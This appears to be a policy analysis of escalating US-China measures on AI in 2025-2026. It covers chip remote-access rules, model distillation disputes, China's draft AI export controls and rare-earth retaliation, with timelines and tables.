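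The timing of the draft controls fits bargaining better than retaliation. In September, the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. After Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, they also agreed to reduce tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the proposal came while the AI talks were making progress. China probably would not have chosen that moment to punish Washington, but it might have wanted a control of its own to bargain with if it expected to negotiate about AI.

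MOFCOM attached no demand to the draft and named no American measure, which weakens the case that the draft was a bargaining move. Work on it had also begun months before the September talks, so the ministries may simply have published it when it was ready. The aims of protecting technology and controlling future releases explain more of the text than bargaining does. Concern about misuse mainly explains the cyber and sensitive-use entries. A licensing system can serve all these purposes.

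Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, said that the draft showed how fragile the trade truce was and warned that Washington might soon respond with restrictions of its own, according to China Money Network. Washington had still not settled its approach by 2 December, when Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between a transactional policy towards China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and computing. China's licences would be more useful to Beijing under the transactional policy, because it could trade easier access to its models for easier access to American chips.

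## American limits on remote chip access and on distillation

Export licences and use bans apply to models that already exist. In 2026 American officials and companies also made it harder for Chinese developers to build new ones. They restricted the computing time on American chips and the outputs of American models that those developers had been getting from abroad.

Chinese developers had obtained the computing time legally, through a gap in the chip controls. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even if its data centre is in another country. But the requirement depended on who received the chips, so a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could buy Nvidia's best processors and rent them by the hour to a laboratory in Beijing. The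 laboratory imported nothing, and BIS had advised that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

Moonshot apparently relied on such rentals. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report by the technology news site The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

### What the November rule covers

The Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. An interim final rule takes effect before the department has collected public comments. Comments on this one are due by 19 January 2027.

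The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to ship advanced chips to some foreign data centres. Exporters need one if they know that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. Officials will review applications case by case.

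The rule still controls shipments of chips rather than their rental, but it restricts rentals indirectly because the licence depends on the data centre's customers, including later ones. If a centre in Thailand buys chips for local banks and then leases them to DeepSeek, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. The rule seems not to cover chips in data centres inside the United States, because nobody exports them. The House has passed a bill to bring remote access itself under the export controls, according to KSL's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*.

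A separate requirement covers five countries where Commerce sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on to China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips there, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The exception is for shipments to an American company or its subsidiary, provided the exporter files reports. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, and governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions and other penalties under the rule.

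| Situation | Licence under the rule |
|---|---|
| Chips for a Chinese company's own data centre abroad | Needed, as since 2023 |
| Chips for a foreign data centre that will supply significant computing power to Chinese companies | Now needed |
| A foreign data centre that starts supplying it after it has received the chips | Now needed |
| A foreign data centre that was already supplying it | Needed within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
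| Chips for a Malaysian company with no Chinese customers | Now needed |
| Chips for an American company's data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | Not needed if the exporter reports the shipment |
| Computing for commercial recommender systems | Exempt from the limit on remote access |

The last exemption is for online retailers and social media companies, so it seems to cover TikTok's recommendation systems. Washington is now willing to let Chinese companies use American chips to run this technology, whose export Beijing restricted in 2020.

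The rule could also make it harder for Chinese companies to run their models abroad, which China's October draft encourages. Under the draft, Baidu, for example, could get an automatic Chinese licence to run its closed ERNIE model in a computing centre in Saudi Arabia. But if it rented a large number of Nvidia chips from a Saudi company to do so, the Saudi company would now need an American licence.

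The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Framework, which Commerce had declined to enforce since May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removes the export category the framework had created for model weights. Commerce gave up its only standing rule on weights while tightening its control of chips, five months after it cut foreigners off from Fable 5.

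### How much computing Chinese companies can still rent

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" computing power as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores

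1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800,

and the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Cornelißen gives similar figures, roughly 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

A cluster of this size is still useful. If each of 750 H100s can perform 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and developers use 40% of that capacity, the cluster does 3 × 10^17 operations a second. Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so Moonshot could train another model like it in about four months. Kimi K3 is much larger. If Moonshot trained it on twice as many tokens as K2, the same cluster would need about two years to train it, by which time the model would be obsolete.

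The threshold appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so two laboratories could not each rent 750 chips in the same building. It also covers "linked" data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one. A developer could still rent smaller clusters from several unconnected operators for experiments or to answer users' questions. But it could not easily combine them for one large training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange results constantly.

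The rule therefore affects the next generation of very large models most. It also relies heavily on data centres to identify their customers and those customers' owners, because a Chinese developer could rent through a company that hides the connection.

### Why the rule came in November

At the end of August, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that the United States was considering such limits. The headline of a later article in The Information, *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, suggests that the industry had expected the rule for some time. The planning therefore began well before China published its draft export controls in October.

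The most likely trigger for the rule was a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang, who had argued against chip controls for years, resigned as chief executive days before the rule came out. He was under scrutiny for his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Calls for tighter controls grew after Huang left, according to *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

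The rule's announcement also suggests disagreement inside the administration. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided blacklisting Chinese companies for fear of escalation. Other officials may therefore have overruled him, or BIS may have wanted Beijing to know whose idea the rule was.

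In January 2026, the Commerce Department had eased its policy on selling certain chips to China itself, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer sends it a large number of prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the new one the student. If x<sub>i</sub> is a prompt and y<sub>i</sub> is the teacher's answer to it, the developer adjusts the student's weights to make

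−(1/n) Σ log p(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)

as small as possible, where n is the number of prompts and p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's answer. The sum shrinks as the student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did.

Distillation is a standard method that developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distillation without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

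Distillation spares the student model's developer the expense of hiring experts to write solutions and of finding good methods by trial and error. It does not replace the rest of training, because the student needs broad knowledge before it can learn much from the teacher model's answers, and it learns only what the prompts draw out of the teacher. Chinese developers therefore need chips as well as outputs, and a shortage of either makes the other more valuable.

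### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI said in January 2025, days after R1's release, that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026, it told the House committee on China that people linked to DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, its family of models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. By September it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

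It is hard to judge from these figures how much the Chinese models gained. If an average exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would come to 200 billion tokens, a little over 1% of the text Moonshot used to train Kimi K2. But developers use such material late in training, when a small amount of good data can greatly improve how a model reasons or uses tools. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and its evidence is incomplete. It knows which accounts sent which prompts, but it has to infer who controlled them and cannot observe what anyone did with the answers.

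DeepSeek gave its most detailed reply in September 2025, in material published with its article on R1 in the journal *Nature*. It denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model contained AI-written text, some of it probably from OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since every developer that trains on recent web pages has the same problem. The reply does not address Anthropic's later accusation, which concerned accounts and prompts rather than AI-written text on the web.

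### Defences against distillation

During 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic introduced stricter systems to detect and block suspected distillation. The companies look for unusual patterns of use, check more carefully who is opening an account, and share information about suspicious activity. Since 2024 OpenAI has also hidden its models' full reasoning and shown users a summary instead, which leaves less for another model to learn from.

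These defences burden honest customers, because a company that tests a model on a million documents may look much like one that is copying it. They also protect only the developers that adopt them. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), Reuters reported in November that Moonshot had started to distil models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access. Nobody can block the distillation of an open-weight model, and some of Meta's models are open-weight. If Washington succeeds in promoting American open-weight models as an alternative to Chinese ones, it will also give Chinese developers better models to distil.

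### The July plan for sanctions

The American government took up the laboratories' complaint after Kimi K3 came out. By 24 July 2026 the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and officials were planning to investigate Chinese AI companies and possibly sanction them.

Distillation was an awkward basis for sanctions. Anthropic and OpenAI held most of the evidence, and publishing it could show distillers how the companies had caught them. American developers had also trained on other people's writing without permission, which made their complaints less credible.

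MOFCOM replied on 27 July, promising "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies. The United States did not impose the sanctions, so MOFCOM did not have to act on its promise. By mid-October, the American government's strongest action against distillation was still the security agencies' September advisory. The laboratories' own defences had done more to restrict distillation than any government measure.

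### The delayed models

In late November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers as under pressure from both the American government and their American rivals. Anonymous insiders at three companies have given some indication of the effect.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with three trillion parameters, in November. Cornelißen, summarising reports by Reuters and The Information, writes that the company was now aiming for the end of the year and that the new restrictions could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters.

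If Moonshot lost all access to foreign computing power, the time between its leading models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 would come out in mid-2027. The News International reports that Moonshot also cancelled a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell processors in an Indonesian data centre.

Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October that their models were three to six months behind the best American ones, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they could no longer distil at all. In the spring, CAISI had already put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, so DeepSeek's estimate of the current gap looks optimistic. The possible increase of three to six months is more useful, because it suggests that DeepSeek's own researchers thought distillation mattered.

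The chip rule cannot have caused the first part of GLM-5.5's delay, because it took effect on 19 November, when a model due that month should have been nearly finished. The News International attributes that part to the blocks on distillation, which were already in place. This explanation comes from insiders at a company listed in Hong Kong, and shareholders may forgive a delay caused by American restrictions more readily than a failed training run. GLM-5.5 is also four times the size of GLM-5.4, and large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons.

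Kimi K4 is not late yet. The mid-2027 date is a forecast that assumes conditions the rule alone does not create, since Chinese companies can still rent below the threshold, apply for licences and use existing services until February. The forecast could still prove right if data centres turn away Chinese customers to avoid legal trouble. According to a headline in The News International, Nvidia stopped shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November, which would affect all customers there. The cancelled Indonesian deal fits this pattern, though Moonshot might have dropped it because of the scandal at Nvidia or the price.

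Alibaba was in a better position. It designs its own chips, and it released a new flagship model, Qwen4-Max, in the week of the rule. It told investors that the rule could affect some of its data centre plans outside China and that it was still assessing the consequences, as Chan reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). The rule could hurt smaller developers more if they lack their own chips or data centres.

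The defences against distillation have therefore probably delayed one model by a month or two, and the chip rule may delay several in 2027. In the long term, the rule could work against its purpose. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the rule limits access to chips in the short term but gives Beijing another reason to develop its own faster.

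### Beijing's response to the chip rule

China's foreign and commerce ministries condemned the rule on 17 November. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means using American law to control what companies in other countries do. The term describes the rule fairly well, because a Thai data centre with a Chinese tenant now needs permission from the US government.

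Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that MOFCOM said China would take "countermeasures" if the United States persisted. This was firmer than the ministry's reply to the DeepSeek order four weeks earlier, because its threat no longer depended on "substantive harm". But it did not specify the countermeasures, and it asked Washington to settle the dispute through talks.

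Both governments had reasons to wait. Stanciuc notes that Xi Jinping was about to host Trump at a summit in Shenzhen, and that the truce reducing their tariffs was due to end in January. The 90-day period for existing data centres runs until 17 February, so Beijing also had time to see how many licences Commerce would grant before judging how much harm the rule had done.

### Would slower Chinese models reduce the conflict?

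Supporters of the chip rule can argue that it reduces the need for bans on Chinese models. Kimi K3 revived the campaign for such bans because it was nearly as good as the best American models. If K4 arrives a year late, American companies will have less reason to build on it, and developers of American open-weight models will have time to catch up. Chips are also easier to control than downloaded files. Slower Chinese progress might even loosen China's export controls, since the October draft restricts some models only while they rank in the global top ten.

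But most American objections to Chinese models do not depend on how advanced the models are. A year-old model is just as risky as a new one if its app sends text to servers in China or if it contains a backdoor. DHS banned DeepSeek even though CAISI had already found that its models were behind. American companies also chose many Chinese models for their price, and they can keep using the weights they already have. A slowdown would weaken the case for a ban mainly where that case rests on competition at the frontier.

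The chip rule gives Beijing an immediate reason to retaliate, because it affects every Chinese developer that rents American chips abroad and interferes with China's trade with other countries. Under the DeepSeek order, one company lost some customers it had barely begun to win. The defences against distillation are less provocative than the chip rule, because private companies are refusing customers they never agreed to serve, and Beijing would find it hard to present that as an act of the American state.

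The chip rule is therefore more likely to add to the conflict than to reduce it, at least until mid-2027, when it will be clear whether Chinese models have fallen behind. Much depends on how Commerce handles licences. If it refuses nearly all of them, Chinese officials will have little to lose by carrying out their threat. If it grants some, each approval gives Beijing a reason to hold back and Washington something to trade when the tariff truce runs out.

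## Retaliation through rare earths in 2025 and drones in 2026

In the autumn of 2025, a dispute over the Entity List spread within two weeks to magnets, ships and a threatened tariff on all Chinese goods. None of these measures concerned AI models. But the truce that ended the dispute that autumn, which runs out in January 2027, still gives both governments a reason to hold back on AI, as Washington did when it left DeepSeek off the Entity List.

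### From the Entity List to rare earths

On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List to every company at least half owned by listed firms. Until then the list had applied only to the organisations it named, so it did not require American exporters to get a licence to supply a listed firm's unlisted subsidiary. The new Affiliates Rule adds together the stakes of several listed firms, so exporters need a licence to supply a company owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler said that loopholes had for too long enabled exports that undermined American security.

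WireScreen (2025) counted about 1,300 China-related parties on the list and more than 20,000 further entities that the rule would add. That total includes companies that have closed, and WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms, had an interest in a high count because exporters would need ownership data to comply. Even half as many additions would have been a much larger expansion than any ordinary round of listings.

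Ten days later, on 9 October, MOFCOM announced new export controls, mostly on rare earths. Manufacturers need several of these 17 metals to make the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines, weapons and data-centre equipment. China had controlled seven of the metals since April and now added five more, along with processing equipment. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) describes further controls on lithium battery equipment and graphite, due to start on 8 November.

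MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) was the most far-reaching document because it applied to goods made outside China. From 1 December, a foreign company would need Chinese permission to export magnets, or parts containing them, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. For example, a German company would need a licence from Beijing to ship a $200 motor to Ohio if the motor's magnets contained 20 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium.

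MOFCOM would in principle refuse exports to foreign military users and to companies on its control lists, including subsidiaries at least 50% owned by a listed company. It would decide case by case on materials for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or smaller and for research on AI with potential military uses. Mineral export controls could therefore affect the AI industry through the factories that make its chips.

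China had never before imposed export controls of this kind on foreign-made goods, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). The controls followed an American model. Washington has long claimed authority over foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology, a practice Chinese officials had long condemned as long-arm jurisdiction.

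### Was it a reply to the Affiliates Rule?

MOFCOM's spokesperson called the rare earth controls "normal actions" to refine China's export control system, and said the ministry had notified other countries in advance. The statement did not call the controls retaliation, but it complained that Washington had introduced a string of restrictions "in just 20 days" since trade talks in Madrid, including the Affiliates Rule.

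The 50% clause suggests a connection, because it appeared in the Chinese notice ten days after Commerce adopted the same threshold, but it isn't conclusive. The US Treasury had used a 50% test in its financial sanctions for years, so Chinese officials could have borrowed the idea earlier. Ten days is also a short time to write controls this extensive, which included lists of alloys and a template for foreign companies to fill in. As with the technology export catalogue in 2020, officials probably had most of the text ready and chose when to release it.

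The rare-earth controls had other possible triggers. Semafor's *China rare-earth export curbs risk $6.5 trillion in production* (2026) attributes them to American tariffs. Washington was also due to start charging fees on Chinese ships on 14 October, and China responded with fees on ships linked to the United States. MOFCOM called China's fees countermeasures and "passive defense", so it was evidently willing to admit retaliation when it responded with a similar measure. But it described the much stronger rare-earth controls as routine.

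President Trump replied a day later, on 10 October, by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "critical software", which he did not define, according to Michigan Public's *China vows to stand firm against Trump's 100% tariff threat* (2025). He justified the threats by accusing China of holding the world captive. MOFCOM answered on 12 October that China did not want a trade war but was "not afraid of it". It also pointed out that the American control list covered more than 3,000 items and China's only about 900.

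### The Busan truce

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, 31 days after the Affiliates Rule. Trump carried out neither of his threats. Each government suspended the measures that had troubled the other most, and Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes the suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and the October rare-earth controls as a direct exchange. Beijing suspended its rule on foreign-made goods, which had not yet taken effect, and in return Washington suspended a rule that had applied to Chinese companies for six weeks.

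The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists the other terms. The United States would cut the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points, leave its higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended and stop charging the port fees for a year. China would suspend the retaliatory tariffs and company listings it had introduced since March, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans in each of the next three years.

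The fact sheet also says China will issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and calls this the "de facto removal" of every control China had imposed since 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. to Ease Tariffs, Ship Fees, Export Restrictions on China* says the White House "claimed" this. The Chinese announcement on gallium and the other metals, MOFCOM's *商务部公告2025年第72号 公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025), is one sentence long and suspends only one clause of the December 2024 controls. Under that clause, MOFCOM would in principle permit no exports of gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials to the United States.

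Most of the suspensions fell due in the second week of November 2026. Both governments extended them, but only by two months.

| Measure | First suspended until | Extended until |
|---|---|---|
| American Affiliates Rule | 9 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, batteries and industrial diamonds | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's additional 24% tariff on American goods | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
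| China's port fees on ships linked to the United States | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's measures against 11 American firms on its unreliable entity list and 16 on its export control list | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |

At trade talks in New York and Washington in September, the two sides agreed to extend their truce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the extension would give them "more time to see what we can do on the economic front", according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The Commerce Department extended its side of the truce in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), and China announced most of its extensions on 9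 November. A 10% Chinese tariff on American goods stayed in force throughout.

The timing of the gallium extension makes it more informative. China announced it on 24 November, as People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. That was eight days after Commerce restricted remote access to advanced chips and a week after MOFCOM threatened countermeasures. Beijing could have retaliated without writing a new rule by letting the suspension lapse, but it extended the suspension by two months, like the others. The September deal may have required this, but Beijing had previously accused Washington of breaking such understandings and used that as grounds for retaliation.

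The extension lasts only two months, which also keeps the threat close. China's tariff commission warned that it would adjust its own tariffs if Washington replaced the ones that American courts had struck down. Trump and Xi were warm towards each other in Shenzhen on 19 November but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new chip restrictions first among the things that could test the détente.

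### The countermeasures of August 2026

During 2026 the two governments clashed over goods that the truce did not cover. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices that use radio before they go on sale in the United States, stopped approving new foreign-made drones in December 2025, though it later allowed some models. It extended the restriction to home routers in March 2026, and to humanoid robots and power inverters, which convert current from solar panels and batteries, in late July. On 31 July the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) added 43 Chinese companies to a list under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act. American customs officers presume that goods from listed companies involve forced labour and block them unless the importer proves otherwise.

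On 5 August China announced five countermeasures. The Japanese trade-control body CISTEC translated the texts in *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026). Most of the measures resemble earlier US actions.

| Chinese measure | What it does | Closest American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter licensing of drone exports to the United States | MOFCOM reviews each shipment of controlled drones, key parts and technology individually | The FCC's restrictions on foreign drones |
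| Sanctions on six American organisations | Nobody in China may do business or cooperate with them | The listing of 43 Chinese companies over forced labour |
| Sanctions on Compliance Testing, an Arizona company | The same | The FCC measures that it allegedly helped to carry out |
| Suspension of factory inspections by American certifiers | Chinese certification bodies may no longer hire them for follow-up checks | The FCC's limits on Chinese test laboratories |
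| National security investigation of imported printers and copiers | Could lead to restrictions or a ban | The FCC's security findings against foreign equipment |

This time MOFCOM made the connection explicit. It named the FCC and DHS, and said China had "no choice but to take necessary countermeasures", as Wu and Leung report in *‘No choice but to take necessary countermeasures’* (2026). It was particularly angry that DHS had acted one day after trade officials from the two countries spoke by video. MOFCOM responded five days after the DHS listing and about a week after the decision on robots, but more than seven months after the one on drones. Beijing seems to have let the FCC's measures accumulate, then answered them all after the DHS listing.

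MOFCOM's list of grievances did not include the planned American sanctions over distillation, although the ministry had promised "all necessary measures" against them on 27 July. The August package was therefore not a response to the dispute over AI models, but it shows the kind of measures MOFCOM can impose within days once it decides that Washington has moved from talk to action.

MOFCOM accused all six organisations in the second row of assisting American sanctions over Xinjiang. Five are companies or industry bodies, including Altana, which maps supply chains, and the sixth is Human Rights in China, a campaign group in New York. The law firm Steptoe argues in its *Sanctions Update* (2026) that Beijing was targeting the "compliance infrastructure" on which American restrictions depend. If auditors and data companies cannot work in China, American importers will struggle to prove where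 their goods come from. That could also hurt Chinese exporters, because an importer who cannot trace a shipment may have to buy elsewhere.

The inspection measure copies an American one more closely. China requires a CCC safety certificate for 106 kinds of product, and certifiers have to keep checking the factories that make them. American manufacturers who sell in China will now need auditors based outside the United States. In May the FCC had moved to stop recognising laboratories in countries that lack a mutual recognition agreement with Washington. It has said that Chinese laboratories test 75% of the devices it certifies. The American measure thus affects far more products than the Chinese one.

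The printer investigation is the first of its kind under the Foreign Trade Law, which also supports the technology export catalogue. MOFCOM has a year to examine office machines that contain foreign-made system software, and can take longer. The investigation covers software from any foreign country, so it may hurt companies from countries outside the dispute, and CISTEC warns that Japanese manufacturers could be affected. The procedure matters more to the AI dispute than the printers do, because the law also lets MOFCOM investigate trade in technology and services. MOFCOM could therefore use the same procedure against American software or cloud services.

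### How much the measures were worth

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that China's autumn 2025 rare-earth controls, if fully implemented, would endanger $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. Carmakers account for nearly half of the total. The figure is the full value of the goods that factories could not finish without the materials, so it is an upper limit rather than a forecast. MOFCOM said it would approve all compliant applications for civilian use.

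The effects of the April 2025 controls give a better idea of the likely damage. Exports of the affected metals and magnets fell sharply for two months. Some carmakers cut output and a few briefly closed factories before licences came through and shipments recovered. If similar delays stopped 5% of the exposed American production for two months, the loss would be about $12.5 billion, far less than $1.5 trillion.

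The Affiliates Rule is harder to value because it required licences from thousands of companies but did not specify how much they bought from the United States. Licensing officers usually refuse applications for Entity List companies, so each affected firm stood to lose most of its supply of controlled American goods. The rule hurt Chinese technology companies in particular, while China's controls could have stopped production in many countries and industries, including some not involved in the dispute.

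The August 2026 exchange was much smaller on both sides. China tightened drone licensing rather than imposing a ban, and the FCC had already closed most of the American market to new Chinese drone models. The controls on parts may hurt more, because American drone makers hoping to replace Chinese products may still depend on Chinese components. MOFCOM called the package restrained. Steptoe considers it targeted and easy to reverse, and notes that it came seven weeks before Xi's planned visit to Washington, so it could also be used in bargaining.

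Beijing had been similarly careful in June, when it answered the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. According to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026), Beijing targeted defence firms, which already did little trade with China, and American rare-earth producers. Targeting the rare-earth producers was shrewder, because they are trying to build an alternative to Chinese supply.

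### Why answer in another field

China has much more leverage to retaliate against American restrictions on its AI through rare earths than through AI products or chips. In 2024 it mined 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refined 91% of them and made 94% of the permanent magnets. Banning ChatGPT or Claude would not punish the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer them in China. Beijing could refuse to buy American chips, but Chinese developers want more of them.

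The cost of being cut off depends mostly on how long a buyer has to go without. As a rough formula,

loss = v × (t − s),

where v is the value of the output that stops each month, t is the number of months until a substitute arrives and s is the number of months that existing stocks last. If s is larger than t, the loss is zero. A carmaker with one month's supply of magnets and a six-month wait for another supplier loses five months of output from the affected models.

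For downloaded model weights, s has no limit, because running a model does not use up its weights the way building cars uses up a stock of magnets. Even if DoorDash needed six months to replace an embedded model, as it estimated, its loss under the formula would be zero.

API access is more like magnets in that the customer has no stock. But the customer can replace it quickly, because other developers sell similar services and a programmer can often switch in days. The replacement may be more expensive. A company that moved from Kimi K3 to Fable 5 would pay an extra $35 per million output tokens, and Moonshot would lose the $15 it had been charging, so the customer's loss would be a little over twice the supplier's. The ratio is far higher for rare earths, which make up less than 1% of a vehicle's value, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment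 put critical mineral security* (2026). Withholding one dollar's worth can therefore hold up more than $100 of cars.

Chinese models could still give Beijing some leverage later. If Chinese developers moved well ahead and stopped publishing weights, foreign customers would find it harder to get an equal substitute. In 2026 the best American models were ahead, so China had no such advantage. In AI, the closer equivalent of rare earths is advanced chips, which Washington controls for now. Chinese developers cannot copy an Nvidia processor as they can a file, and few companies can make a good replacement. But chips already in China keep working for years, so cutting off chips takes longer to hurt than cutting off magnets. Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad are the exception, because the operator can end the lease at once.

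China's rare-earth leverage weakens over time, and using it accelerates the decline. After China restricted exports in 2010, Japan cut its demand for rare earths by 30%. China's share of refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to reach 70% by 2035 if new projects open on schedule. The agency estimates that meeting demand outside China would require around $60 billion of investment over ten years, less than 1% of the annual production at risk. But it notes that some processing equipment comes almost entirely from China and takes years to obtain elsewhere, and that the suspended October controls would restrict this equipment too.

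Stockpiles would help sooner. A reserve equal to a year of exposed imports would cost countries outside China around $200 million a year to maintain, and would raise s in the formula to 12 months. But most of the material would have to come from China, which could refuse licences to buyers it suspected of hoarding. The shortage of magnet production will last longest. Even with their planned expansions, existing factories outside China would meet less than a fifth of non-Chinese demand in 2035, and the new projects announced so far would not close the gap. Beijing therefore has little reason to use its rare-earth controls soon, and can hold them in reserve through several more rounds of the dispute over AI.

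## Whether the measures amount to an escalating exchange

Beijing and Washington traded measures within days in their disputes over rare earths and drones. The restrictions on AI models are harder to read as an exchange, because several drew no clear reply. For each main case, the table shows what prompted the measure, how the other government replied, how many days passed in between, and where the case stood in early December 2026.

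| Trigger | Measure | Reply | Days | Field of the reply | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's data on Americans | US order to sell TikTok, 14 August 2020 | New Chinese technology export list, 28 August (Beijing denied a link) | 14 | Technology exports | Partly: the White House revoked a related order in 2021 |
| Listed firms' use of subsidiaries | US Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Chinese rare-earth controls, 9 October (Beijing called them normal) | 10 | Minerals | Both governments suspended them |
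| The Affiliates Rule or tariffs (disputed) | Chinese rare-earth controls, 9 October 2025 | US threat of a 100% tariff, 10 October | 1 | Tariffs and software | Trump never carried out the threat |
| Meta's purchase of Manus | Chinese order to undo it, 27 April 2026 | None known | – | – | No |
| Alleged military ties | Pentagon list of Chinese companies, 8 June 2026 | Chinese controls on ten US companies, 22 June | 14 | Defence and minerals | Not known |
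| A way around Fable 5's safeguards | US order to Anthropic, 12 June 2026 | None known | – | – | Yes, after 18 days |
| Kimi K3 and alleged distillation | US plan for sanctions, July 2026 | Promise of "all necessary measures", 27 July | About 3 | Words only | Washington did not carry it out |
| Fears about data and security | US order against DeepSeek, signed 24 July 2026, public 19 October | Protests, 20 October | 1 after publication | Words only | No |
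| Security and forced labour | US limits on devices and importers, the last on 31 July 2026 | Five Chinese countermeasures, 5 August | 5 | Drones, product testing, printers | Not known |
| Misuse or loss of technology (disputed) | China's draft AI controls, 16 October 2026 | None known | – | – | Still a draft |
| Chinese use of rented chips | US rule on remote access, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures, 17 November | 1 | Words only | No |

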